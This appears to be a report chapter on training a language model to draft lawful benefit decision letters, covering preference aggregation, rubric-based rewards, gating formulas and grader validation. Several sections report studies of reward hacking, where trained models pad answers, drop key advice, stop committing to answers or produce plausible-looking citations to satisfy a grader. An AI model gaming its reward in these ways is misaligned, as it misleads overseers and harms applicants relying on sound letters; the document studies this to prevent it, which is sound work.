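Two of the three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, even though each annotator is consistent. A reward that matched them would need *r*(A) > *r*(B) > *r*(C) > *r*(A), which is impossible. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, in general, a reward can represent a set of preferences only if they contain no such cycle.

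A reward model trained on these votes will give all three drafts the same reward, so it will predict an even split for each pair, although the annotators split two to one every time. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that pooling many annotators' comparisons this way is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank. With two points for first place and one for second, each draft gets three points.

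If all three drafts were lawful, the tie would do little harm, because the office could send any of them. But Draft A ignores the doctor's note and may therefore be unlawful, yet it ties with the others and beats Draft B in a direct vote.

Cycles require a fairly even split between priorities, so an office whose lawyers broadly agree on what matters will probably see few. Milder violations of the model are more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions, including that a single number determines preferences and that the annotator's identity makes no difference, and notes that practice often violates them. If only one lawyer sees each pair, the training data favour A or B depending on who happened to receive it.

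Tan and colleagues add that a single person may be unable to rank two options that are good in very different ways. An annotator who must choose anyway will produce a label that looks like any other. Tan and colleagues accept a single score for narrow tasks where people willingly trade one value against another, such as quality against cost when buying groceries. Some choices about decision letters are like this, such as how much detail to include in a lawful explanation, but the choice of whether to hear the applicant at all is not.

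### A court ruling as one more vote

A legal norm binds the office whether or not annotators like it. Suppose annotators compare 1,000 pairs of short and fuller refusals for the training data, and choose the short one 900 times because it is easier to read. The country's highest administrative court then rules that such short refusals are unlawful. If the supplier adds the ruling as one more comparison, the share favouring short refusals falls only from 90% to 89.9%.

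Every lower court and office would have to follow that ruling, but the reward model would hardly change. The supplier could remove the 900 outdated labels, but it would first have to find them, and the labels don't record that the annotators were choosing between short and full reasons. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* makes a similar point about language models generally. Their training favours whatever most of the data contains, whereas constitutional law exists partly to protect minorities from the majority.

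Tan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept because it expresses only that one option ranks above another. A person who prefers an option might enjoy it more, tend to choose it, or judge it better after considering everything. People usually form preferences from reasons and values, but the preference alone doesn't reveal which ones. A theory of how to satisfy preferences also doesn't establish whether anyone ought to have them.

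Tan and colleagues give the example of a survey asking people whether they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories. Most say yes, but that doesn't settle whether the model should write them, and Tan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto. In a rubric, a gate gives a legal requirement the same kind of veto. They also warn that if most annotators don't notice a form of discrimination, training on the majority's labels will teach the model to discriminate.

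"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" concludes that developers should align AI systems with standards appropriate to their social role, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. Legislatures and courts have already set many of the standards for a system that drafts benefit decisions. The office's annotators can provide evidence about what the standards require in a case, but they have no authority to replace them.

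### What the label leaves out

A court that annuls a refusal explains why. The office can correct the fault, a later court can decide that the reasoning doesn't cover a different case, and the losing side can often appeal. An annotator usually records only which draft they preferred.

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) shows how a record of preferences can mislead. In one comparison, a user wrote to a chatbot in nonsense words. One response asked the user to rephrase in English, while the other was longer, named the words it didn't understand and asked what they meant. The annotator preferred the longer response and gave tone as the reason in a written explanation, describing the request for English as dismissive. Without that explanation, an observer might conclude that the annotator wanted more detail.

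A reward model trained on choices between decision letters can go wrong in the same way, by learning to reward warmth or length instead of attention to the file. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that annotators may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. They may also reward an outcome they like. An annotator who feels sorry for Ms Berg might choose a poorly reasoned award over a well-reasoned refusal, and one who worries about public money might prefer a poorly reasoned refusal.

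Nobody can appeal these choices individually. Ms Berg can challenge the decision in her case, but she can't find out which of several thousand labels made the model write it as it did. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* cites the phrase "the tyranny of the crowdworker" to describe the power this gives the people who compare the outputs, who are often paid by the task.

### How annotators use their discretion

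Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, set out to measure that power. They borrow the idea of discretion from legal theory and define alignment discretion as the latitude annotators have in deciding which output is better. To find out when annotators have it, they take a list of principles and check which of two responses each principle favours. There are three possible results, and the examples here apply them to decision letters:

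- **Consensus**: at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other. One letter gives fuller reasons and is just as clear.
- **Conflict**: the principles favour different responses. One letter gives fuller reasons, but the other is clearer.
- **Indifference**: no principle favours either. The letters differ only in whether the date comes first.

When the principles agree, the annotator should have nothing to decide. Buyl and colleagues call a choice against that consensus arbitrary, and measure how often annotators make one. When principles conflict, the researchers count how often the annotator sides with each. If annotators choose the clearer letter in 80 of 100 conflicts between clarity and full reasons, clarity has a "supremacy" of 0.8 over full reasons. They then combine these results into a ranking of all the principles, much as chess ratings combine the results of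 many games. The discrepancy between two annotators is the share of pairs of principles that they rank in opposite orders. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about half the pairs.

They applied this to two public datasets of human preferences about safety, using 2,354 comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4o judged which response each of 21 principles favoured, including "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". The principles conflicted in about 15% to 20% of comparisons. When there was a consensus among the principles, human annotators chose against it 28.9% of the time in the Anthropic data and between 14% and 20% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF, depending on what they were comparing.

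The table gives results for the Anthropic data. The researchers trained a reward model on the human choices, then used it to train a language model.

| Who or what chose | Choices against a consensus | Discrepancy with human ranking of principles |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 28.9% | – |
| Reward model (Llama-3 8B) | 21.8% | 14.3% |
| Language model (Llama-3 8B) before training on the reward | 66.1% | 69.0% |
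| The same language model after training | 67.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.65% | 35.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 36.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 52.8% |

The reward model learned the annotators' priorities fairly well, but the language model trained on it did not. An office that checked only the reward model could be badly misled about the letters the language model would write. However, Buyl and colleagues measured the language model's priorities by having it choose between two responses, and it may follow different priorities when it writes. The models in the table also date from 2024.

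The human annotators most often sided with principles against conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and least often with helpfulness, obedience and free speech. That makes sense for data about avoiding harm. But no principle prevailed in every conflict, and some legal norms must always prevail. Buyl and colleagues cite the European prohibition of torture as an example.

"Arbitrary" is a harsh word for some of these choices. The 21 principles came from a separate project, so an annotator who went against all of them may have had a good reason that wasn't on the list. GPT-4o may also have misapplied a principle, and its own figure of 0.65% is low mainly because its verdicts make up the consensus. An office could run the test more fairly by giving its lawyers the legal criteria first and having other lawyers decide which letter each criterion favours. If a quarter of the choices still went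 against every criterion, the office would need to find out whether the labels or the criteria were wrong.

### What can be said for comparisons

Courts also weigh and compare. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes a judge who searches earlier cases for a pattern, finds that several readings fit them equally well, and has to choose one. A language model similarly extends patterns from its training data, and annotators' choices steer it towards some continuations over others. In both judging and model training, decided examples give general words much of their meaning.

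Judges do not always know exactly why they favour one reading. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose theory the paper discusses, conceded that their balancing of principles can become "a matter of feel or instinct rather than analysis". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people can often agree on the result of a case without agreeing on the theory behind it. His argument is probably the best defence of preference labels. If three lawyers with different views of administrative law all prefer the same letter, their agreement is worth having even if they would explain it differently.

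The parallel is weaker once the choice has been made. A judge must publish reasons, which later courts can apply or reject. Buyl and colleagues point out that precedents also develop case by case, which gives courts time to correct mistakes, while a trained model can repeat a mistake across millions of conversations at once. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* itself proposes ranking the principles given to a model and adding higher principles for resolving conflicts. One such higher principle might be that majority opinion usually prevails but yields when basic rights are at stake.

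Tan and colleagues also partly defend current practice. Developers usually ask annotators whether a response is truthful or follows its instructions, rather than what they personally like, so the answers are judgments about a standard, even if researchers call them preferences. An office can do the same by asking "Which letter deals better with the circumstances the applicant put forward?" instead of "Which letter is better?" This removes much of the influence of tone and sympathy, but the answer still doesn't show whether either letter deals with those circumstances well enough.

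Lawyers could simply label each letter as lawful or unlawful, with a separate label for each duty. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, built legal preference data from direct labels of this general kind, though language models did the labelling. They took 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and gave four models various sets of passages to answer from. Half the sets lacked the passage with the answer, so the right response was to decline to answer. A grader labelled each of the 2,400 responses in a fixed order:

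1. Did the model answer or decline, as the passages required?
2. Did the passages support the answer?
3. Was the answer correct?
4. Did it include the essential conditions and exceptions?

Pairs of responses were compared on questions in a fixed order, and the first question on which they differed determined which was better. When the passages lacked the answer, only the first question in the order counted. A fixed order can't produce cyclic preferences, and it gives a reason for each preference, which an unexplained choice doesn't. Reward models trained on such data improved by up to 25.6 percentage points at picking the better response, and some of the improvement carried over to questions about American housing statutes. The best results required balancing the lengths of the responses, because differences in length otherwise distorted the training.

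But Franzone and colleagues then turned the labels into pairs and discarded ties, which left 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons. A tie can mean that both responses were good or that both failed in the same way. If two drafts to Ms Berg both ignore her discharge letter and are otherwise equal, the pair is discarded, and the training data no longer shows that both were unlawful. An office that has paid lawyers to label each letter should keep those labels and train on them directly.

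### Learning from stated reasons

Annotators can also write down why they chose a response. Bell and colleagues developed a method that uses a language model to turn these explanations into general principles. The method groups similar principles, uses the language model to summarise each group, and keeps the principles that best predict the annotators' choices. It then adds principles from a survey in which people described, before using any particular model, how they thought AI should behave. Bell and colleagues compared the resulting constitution with one inferred from preference labels alone.

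Of 51 participants, 41 personally preferred the new constitution. But this doesn't establish that the written reasons caused this preference, because half of the new constitution came from the survey, which the other method didn't use. All 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new constitution, and those themes were much more common in the survey than in the annotators' reasons. When another 50 participants rated the principles one at a time, they showed little preference for either set.

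Learning from ordinary use can miss important norms. Bell and colleagues point out that people rarely comment on a principle the model already follows, or on a serious risk that seldom arises. Suppose one applicant in a thousand needs a hearing because the office relies on information that contradicts what the applicant supplied. Lawyers comparing a few hundred letters might never mention the right to be heard, so a specification built from their comments could omit it, even though the statute includes it.

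Bell and colleagues call their principles candidates that the people affected should still discuss and approve. A benefits office would need a different check, because agreement among its annotators can't make an unlawful principle lawful. For each comparison, a lawyer could write a sentence such as "The second letter addresses the discharge letter, as section 3:46 requires." Because the sentence cites the provision, a colleague could dispute the lawyer's reading, and the office could find the labels that a new ruling affects.

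### What a rubric repairs

A specification with separate criteria and legal sources goes further in the same direction, but it doesn't repair everything.

| What comparisons lose | What a rubric can restore | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The point at which a letter becomes lawful | A gate that each letter passes or fails on its own | The grader may apply the gate wrongly |
| Conflicting priorities among annotators | A fixed formula, which cannot produce a cycle | Somebody has to choose the formula |
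| The reason for a verdict | A separate verdict on each criterion | The grader's explanation may not show what caused its verdict |
| The authority of a norm over personal taste | A source for each criterion, which a new ruling can replace | Reward makes compliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it |
| A way to challenge the judgment | Criteria that lawyers and the public can dispute | The applicant can challenge the decision, but not the reward behind it |

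With the fixed formula, the three annotators who disagreed about Ms Berg's letter would still disagree, but the person who sets the weights would have settled the matter for them. That is an improvement if the weights are public and somebody has to justify them. An office that copies a supplier's default weights has only moved the discretion from the annotators to the supplier.

Someone also has to update rubrics to reflect court rulings. If a court annuls Ms Berg's refusal because the office ignored her discharge letter, the correction may take one line in a rubric, compared with hundreds of labels in a preference dataset. But a lawyer still has to read the judgment and notice that the line is wrong.

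## Combining the criteria into a reward for training

A rubric gives a separate verdict on each criterion, but training needs one number per letter. The formula that combines the verdicts determines which faults in a letter can be offset by its strengths. With the wrong formula, a model can learn to write unlawful letters even if every criterion is sound and the grader applies them all correctly.

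### The weighted sum

Developers most often use a weighted sum. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write it as

*r* = Σ *w*<sub>*j*</sub>*c*<sub>*j*</sub> / Σ *w*<sub>*j*</sub>

where *w*<sub>*j*</sub> is the weight of criterion *j*, and *c*<sub>*j*</sub> is 1 if the letter meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by the total weight normalises the reward, so it runs from 0 to 1 whether a file's rubric is long or short.

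Suppose the benefits office uses seven criteria, and the model writes two drafts refusing Ms Berg.

| Criterion | Weight | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | 3 | Met | Met |
| Decisive facts | 5 | Met | Met |
| Answer to the hospital argument | 4 | Not met | Met |
| Appeal route | 3 | Met | Met |
| Plain language | 2 | Met | Not met |
| Tone | 1 | Met | Not met |
| Contact for help | 2 | Met | Not met |
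| Reward | 20 | 16/20 = 0.80 | 15/20 = 0.75 |

Letter A is well written and gives the dates of her stay, but it doesn't explain why the stay doesn't excuse the delay. Letter B contains everything the law requires, but its language is stiff and it has no telephone number. Letter A gets the higher total, even though a court could annul it, because plain language, tone and a contact are together worth 5 points and the missing explanation is worth 4.

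Gunjal and colleagues tested rubric rewards on about 20,000 medical prompts, each with its own list of 7 to 20 criteria. Their best version beat a model trained on a grader's overall mark out of ten by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. A single list of generic criteria for every prompt did worse than rubrics for each prompt. For Ms Berg, the criterion "answers the main argument" should therefore become "explains why a stay from 3 to 5 February did not prevent her from applying by 1 March".

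In Gunjal and colleagues' best version, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one mark instead of using the sum, so the weights did not need tuning. They found fixed weights brittle but easier to interpret, and they leave the choice to developers. A public authority has good reason to want the weights to be visible, because a single mark doesn't show how much the hospital argument counted.

### Comparing drafts of the same letter

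Reinforcement learning uses these rewards to compare drafts. In GRPO, the method that Gunjal and colleagues used, the model writes several answers to one prompt (16 in their experiments), and the training program turns each reward into an "advantage":

*A*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − μ) / σ

Here μ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around that average. Training makes drafts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

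Suppose the model also writes two weaker drafts for Ms Berg, which score 0.55 and 0.50. The four scores then average 0.65, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. Letter A has an advantage of +1.18 and Letter B has +0.78, so training pushes the model towards both letters, but more strongly towards Letter A, which ignores her argument.

The office could try to fix this by raising the weights. If each of the first four criteria weighs 6, a letter that meets all four scores at least 24 out of 29, and a letter that misses one scores at most 23. But adding another service criterion worth 2 points would raise that maximum to 25, so a letter that misses one of the four could outscore a letter that meets them all. Letter A would still score 0.79, and training would still favour it in any group where the other drafts scored lower.

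### Gates and their price

A gate removes the compensation. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the weighted sum by the verdict on each criterion that a response must not fail, so one failure reduces the whole reward to zero. The office can do the same with its first four criteria:

*r*<sub>gated</sub> = *r* × *c*<sub>1</sub> × *c*<sub>2</sub> × *c*<sub>3</sub> × *c*<sub>4</sub>

| Draft | What it lacks | Weighted sum | Advantage | Reward with gates | Advantage |
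|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Answer to the hospital argument | 0.80 | +1.18 | 0 | −0.58 |
| B | Plain language, tone, contact | 0.75 | +0.78 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| C | Decisive facts, answer to the hospital argument | 0.55 | −0.78 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | Decisive facts, plain language, tone, contact | 0.50 | −1.18 | 0 | −0.58 |

Training now favours only Letter B. The three service criteria matter only when comparing letters that pass all four gates. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design for questions about images. Its reward falls to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Across three sets of training data, the whole method beat training on a checkable final answer by 0.8 to 1.7 points, but it had several other new parts, so the gate may not have caused the improvement.

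The price is that the model gets less to learn from. Letter A lacks one paragraph and Letter C lacks most of its substance, but both now receive zero. Suppose a draft passes each gate 60% of the time, independently of the others. The share of drafts that pass all four is

0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13

or 13%. The chance that a group of eight contains none is then

(1 − 0.13)⁸ ≈ 0.33

In about a third of groups, every draft gets zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the file. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) defends partial credit because it gives the model a denser signal than all-or-nothing scoring does.

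Assuming independence somewhat overstates the waste, since a model that ignores the file will tend to fail several gates in the same draft. The waste also falls quickly as the model improves. If it passes each gate 90% of the time, about 66% of drafts pass all four and almost no group of eight is wasted. An office could therefore begin with worked examples or partial credit and add the gates later. But gates also magnify the grader's mistakes, because a good letter loses its whole reward if the grader wrongly fails it on one gate.

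Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, propose a softer gate. They start from the observation that some criteria deserve credit only if others hold. For example, an answer to the hospital argument is worth little if the letter has the dates wrong. Their formula discounts a criterion's score *p*<sub>*i*</sub> for each criterion *j* that it depends on:

*q*<sub>*i*</sub> = *p*<sub>*i*</sub> × Π [*q*<sub>*j*</sub> + (1 − *q*<sub>*j*</sub>)λ]

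where Π multiplies the terms together and λ is the share of the credit that survives if criterion *j* fails. They set λ at 0.6 for a weak dependency, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 where the second criterion applies only if the first one holds. Suppose the grader gives the answer to the hospital argument 0.9, but puts the chance that the decisive facts are right at only 0.3. With λ at 0.2, the discounted score is 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.40.

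They compared this with a plain sum and with a hard version that cancels a criterion completely when the one it depends on fails. The table gives the scores of two small models on PLawBench, a legal benchmark.

| Formula | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 68.4 | 69.5 |
| Hard gates | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Soft gates | 75.2 | 76.9 |

Hard gates ranked last here and on the medical and writing benchmarks. This is the best available evidence on how much strict gates lower scores in legal work. These gates cancelled individual criteria, so gates that cancel the whole reward might well lower scores further. But an average benchmark score doesn't show how many answers lacked something essential, which is what would matter to a court.

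The office can train with soft gates, which let the model learn from a letter that is nearly lawful, and then apply hard gates to each finished draft. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) instead leaves the rubric out of the reward and uses it only to discard whole groups of answers that fail. On medical questions and paragraph revision, this worked better than mixing the rubric into the reward, but it made little difference on a contract task.

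### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how much damage a plain sum can do. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts using a weighted sum as the reward, then measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria for each case, the kind that training rewards. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that practising physicians agreed on and that the training never used, such as whether the answer clearly states that the patient needs emergency care.

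Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required the reply not to bury the referral in text.

The researchers could see the cause before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A model can therefore get a higher reward by dropping the key advice and adding a medical term.

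They then sorted the criteria into a few groups, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient, and gave credit for a group only if all its criteria were met. They also gave each group a condition that voids its credit, such as delaying urgent care.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
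| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Groups, rewritten with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| All criteria in one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall mark for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Every change to how the criteria were combined improved the results, but changing the weights or shortening the answers made little difference. Strictness seems to matter less, because groups with partial credit reached 36.3. In all the better versions, no criterion earns points by itself. Putting all the criteria in one group had the same drawback as a strict gate. In about two-thirds of the sets of eight answers, all eight received the same reward, twice the share in the Berg calculation.

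None of these rewards restored appropriateness to its starting level. The grouped reward still sums the scores of its groups, so a model can still score higher by writing more, and the answers from the grouped version were about three times as long as the untrained model's.

These are medical results, and a language model did the scoring. The mechanism should carry over to law, because the sum works the same way in any field and Letter A gains undeserved points from it just as the medical model did. Legal rubrics are also full of criteria that a model can meet just by mentioning something, such as a section number or a hospital stay. The parts of a legal reason depend on each other much as the steps of a medical protocol do, since a rule doesn't explain a decision without the facts.

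The size of the drop is harder to predict. On similar tests of appropriateness, the weighted sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue. It raised them by 16.0 in writing tasks, a gain the researchers can't fully explain. A refusal letter is shorter than a medical consultation and has a more fixed form, which leaves less room for padding. An office can test its own case by repeating the editing test on its drafts. It would add "We have taken your hospital stay into account" to some letters, delete the explanation from others, and check whether the reward changes in the right direction. This requires no training and no new data.

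### Experiments with legal rewards

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used a deliberately flawed reward to train Qwen3-8B on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question. The reward measured only how much an answer looked like a lawyer's, by counting citations, legal jargon and words, with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 0.500, which is what guessing would achieve, to 0.072.

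The model had mostly stopped giving answers. Before training, 90.0% of its responses contained a properly formatted "yes" or "no", and afterwards only 10.9% did. Sahoo and Shenk show that never committing to an answer is the best strategy under such a reward. But there is also a simpler explanation, which is that the answers may have been cut off. The model could write at most 256 tokens (pieces of words), the prompt told it to put the answer last, and the reward kept increasing with length beyond what would fit. Responses grew until they reached the limit. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations without repeating the test with a higher limit. When the trained model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, but it gave only about 35 answers.

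Either way, the reward caused the failure, and the repairs are useful for decision letters. The letter should state the result first. A citation should earn credit only after software has checked it against a database, because all 12 case names the researchers extracted from one set of the trained model's responses looked plausible, and one, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times. The reward for correctness also has to exceed about 2 points for a short correct answer to compete with a typical long response, because a bare "yes" scored about −1.1 and the long response about 1.0.

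A rubric about legal substance does better. Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *LexReward*, worked with legal experts to divide the quality of Chinese legal texts into style, elements (the parties, facts, statutes and result) and the chain of reasoning. They scored answers against a rubric for each and turned the scores into preference pairs. They used the pairs both to train Qwen3-8B directly and to train reward models for reinforcement learning.

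| Training of Qwen3-8B | Style (out of 10) | Elements (out of 100) | Chain (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.08 | 57.78 | 53.55 |
| Imitating worked examples | 7.32 | 60.62 | 55.99 |
| Directly on preference pairs | 5.21 | 58.13 | 54.47 |
| Reinforcement learning, simple rule as reward | 8.43 | 60.86 | 55.29 |
| Reinforcement learning, rubric-based reward model | 8.54 | 66.66 | 56.40 |

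The rubric-based reward came first in every column. Its lead on elements was substantial, but on the chain of reasoning it was only 0.41 points ahead of imitation. The simple rule, which rewarded a correct final answer, did barely better than imitation on elements and slightly worse on the chain of reasoning. This supports rewarding the grounds as well as the result.

These gains come from criminal and civil cases, and Cai and colleagues trained a separate model for each column, so they never had to trade style against reasoning. When they merged the three reward models into one, the merged model was worse at choosing between texts on both style and reasoning. The style reward measures how closely a text resembles real judgments, so an office that built the same reward from its own archive would reward the model for sounding like its old letters.

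Su, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Judgment Document Generation via Agentic Legal Information Collection and Rubric-Guided Optimization*, combined their criteria into one reward for a model that drafts complete criminal judgments. The reward weights legal correctness at 0.6, structure at 0.3 and reasoning at 0.1. For the smaller of their two models, a combined measure of how accurately and completely it cited statutes rose from 0.67 after imitation training to 0.72 with the full system. Accuracy on fines fell from 0.497 to 0.486. The full system also had a better search tool, so the reward explains only part of the gain.

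The reasoning part of that reward is somewhat suspect because it measures whether the model's notes have a suitable length and avoid repetition, which is close to what Sahoo and Shenk rewarded. At a weight of 0.1, though, it can't do much harm. *LegalEvolver* (2026), a system that predicts judgments, uses its rubric more substantively, to reward how the model searches legal sources. The rubric gives nothing to a model that never searches, and the system adds a separate reward for the correct outcome. A benefits office could reward the steps of proper care in a similar way.

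### What models learn to exploit

Su et al. and Cai et al. trained for a fixed period and reported the final scores. Two other studies tracked models during training, and both found that models learn to satisfy the grader faster than they learn to write better answers.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong grader, and had three leading models check the grader's verdicts. At regular intervals, they measured the share of criteria newly credited by the grader that all three checkers rejected. In the medical runs, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak grader but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

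The errors fell into three kinds, which were about equally common. Sometimes the grader accepted part of a requirement as the whole, such as a letter that gives the date of the application but not the dates of the stay. It also credited points that the text only implied, and accepted text that was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. In Ms Berg's case, an error of the last kind would be accepting a letter that only mentions hospitals.

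They also found a problem that a better grader would not have solved. When the three checkers used the rubric, they preferred the answer from the model trained with the strong grader on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without the rubric, the same checkers preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. After training, completeness improved by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

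The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded responses for including things. In a sample of 500 prompts, criteria of that kind carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. The office's rubric for Ms Berg has the same imbalance. Five of its seven criteria, worth 17 of the 20 points, reward the letter for containing something. None penalises a ground for refusal that the file doesn't support, or a page of irrelevant rules. The office should add criteria for these faults. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* treats such criteria as penalties that deduct points when a response has the fault and add none when it doesn't, so a model can't earn easy points by avoiding mistakes it would never have made.

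A model can exploit a fixed rubric because the same trick earns reward at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) suggest a simple countermeasure, which is to remove a random share of the criteria from the reward at each step. They score all the drafts in a group on the same remaining criteria to keep the comparison fair.

One study trained Qwen3-8B with a weaker grader and had a stronger one check the model's answers every 20 steps. When no criteria were dropped, the stronger grader's score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker grader's score kept rising to 72%. Removing about half the criteria raised the stronger grader's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Smaller models usually improved too, but the best share of criteria to remove varied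 between them.

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the stronger grader's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with it. Removing 60% of the criteria was worse than removing none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the drafts was also worse, perhaps because the model is learning to exploit those criteria.

Dropout also works poorly when two criteria are nearly the same. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Otherwise, at least one remains and still rewards the trick. Yang and colleagues got better results by removing similar criteria together.

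Dropout is awkward for a legal rubric because, if half the criteria disappear at each step, a letter that ignores the hospital argument will lose no points for it about half the time. An office could keep its four gates in place and drop only the other criteria, but Yang and colleagues did not test that, and the gates would then be the fixed target that dropout is meant to avoid. The more dependable lesson from both studies is to check the model regularly with a grader not used in training, and to stop training when that grader's score begins to fall.

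### Using the rubric without training

An office can use its rubric without training a model. It can put the rubric in the model's instructions, or have the model write several drafts and let a grader pick one that passes.

| Use of the rubric | After a new court ruling | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing the model | The office edits the instructions | The model may not follow them |
| Filtering drafts | The office edits the rubric | Several drafts for every letter, and sometimes none passes |
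| Training the model | The supplier trains and tests again | The model learns to exploit the reward |

Instructions take the least effort, but the evidence for relying on them alone is weak. Zhao and colleagues found that telling models to cover every condition barely reduced incomplete grounds. In Su and colleagues' experiment, showing the smaller model example judgments did not improve its citations. The models in that experiment were small, so an office should test a stronger one with the same instructions.

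One result hints that instructions could achieve more. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how closely a model's ordinary responses resembled those it favoured when given the rubric. During training, this resemblance rose and fell almost in step with the three checkers' quality ratings. Training may therefore work partly by getting the model to do without the rubric what it would already have done with it.

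Filtering has more direct support. Cai and colleagues had five models answer each question and used their rubric to choose among the answers. The chosen answers averaged 60.27 on elements, compared with an average of 49.63 for the five models. Choosing with the reward model they had trained from the rubric gave 66.32, close to the 66.66 that reinforcement learning achieved. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the filter could draw on five different models, but they suggest that an office can get much of the benefit without changing a model. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) also used one rubric grader to pick the best of 16 drafts and to train a model. Training on the grader's best and worst responses raised the average score on instruction-following tests from 53.9 to 57.9.

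A filter doesn't need to learn from failed drafts, so it can apply the gates strictly. With the 13% pass rate from the earlier calculation, a set of eight drafts contains at least one that passes about 67% of the time, and the office can send files with no passing draft to an official. Filtering doesn't adapt the drafts to the grader as training does, but the grader can still pass a bad draft. Rho and Lee's warning applies here too, because each additional draft is another chance for that error. The office should take a draft that passes the gates rather than generate dozens in search of the highest score.

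Filtered drafts can also serve as worked examples for the model to imitate. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a model that imitated the example answers released with the medical rubrics reached 66.3 on appropriateness, above the untrained model and far above every version trained with a reward. The larger of the two models also lost 12 points on a science test as a result. Gunjal and colleagues found the opposite on HealthBench, where imitating expert answers scored 20.4% and rubric training scored 35.9%. The quality of the examples probably matters a lot, so lawyers should check them before training.

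Grading needn't make reinforcement learning expensive. *Autorubric* (2026) reports spending about $12 on grading for a small, 50-step training run. The score on 81 test prompts rose modestly, from 0.756 to 0.795, but the researchers had used those same prompts to pick the best version of the model. The average score on the training prompts began to fall after the third of five passes through the data.

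Training makes the most sense when too few drafts pass the filter. At a pass rate of 13%, the office needs between seven and eight drafts on average for each letter that passes. If training raised the pass rate for each gate from 60% to 90%, the office would need between one and two. The filter should stay in place after training, but with a different grader. A model that has learned to exploit the training grader's errors will get past a filter that uses the same grader.

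## Checking the grader against lawyers and court rulings

Whether an office uses its grader for training or for filtering, it needs to know how often the grader's verdicts are wrong. A good test checks them against both court rulings and labels from administrative lawyers. Court rulings are authoritative, but courts review few letters. Lawyers can label many more, although they sometimes disagree with each other.

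### Building the test set

1. The office collects decisions that courts upheld and decisions that courts annulled, each with the file as it stood when the official decided.
2. A lawyer reads each ruling and records which criteria it settles.
3. At least three other administrative lawyers label every letter, criterion by criterion, without seeing the ruling or each other's labels.
4. The office measures how far the lawyers agree with each other and with the courts.
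5. The grader labels the same letters, and the office compares its verdicts with the lawyers' and the courts', separately for each criterion.

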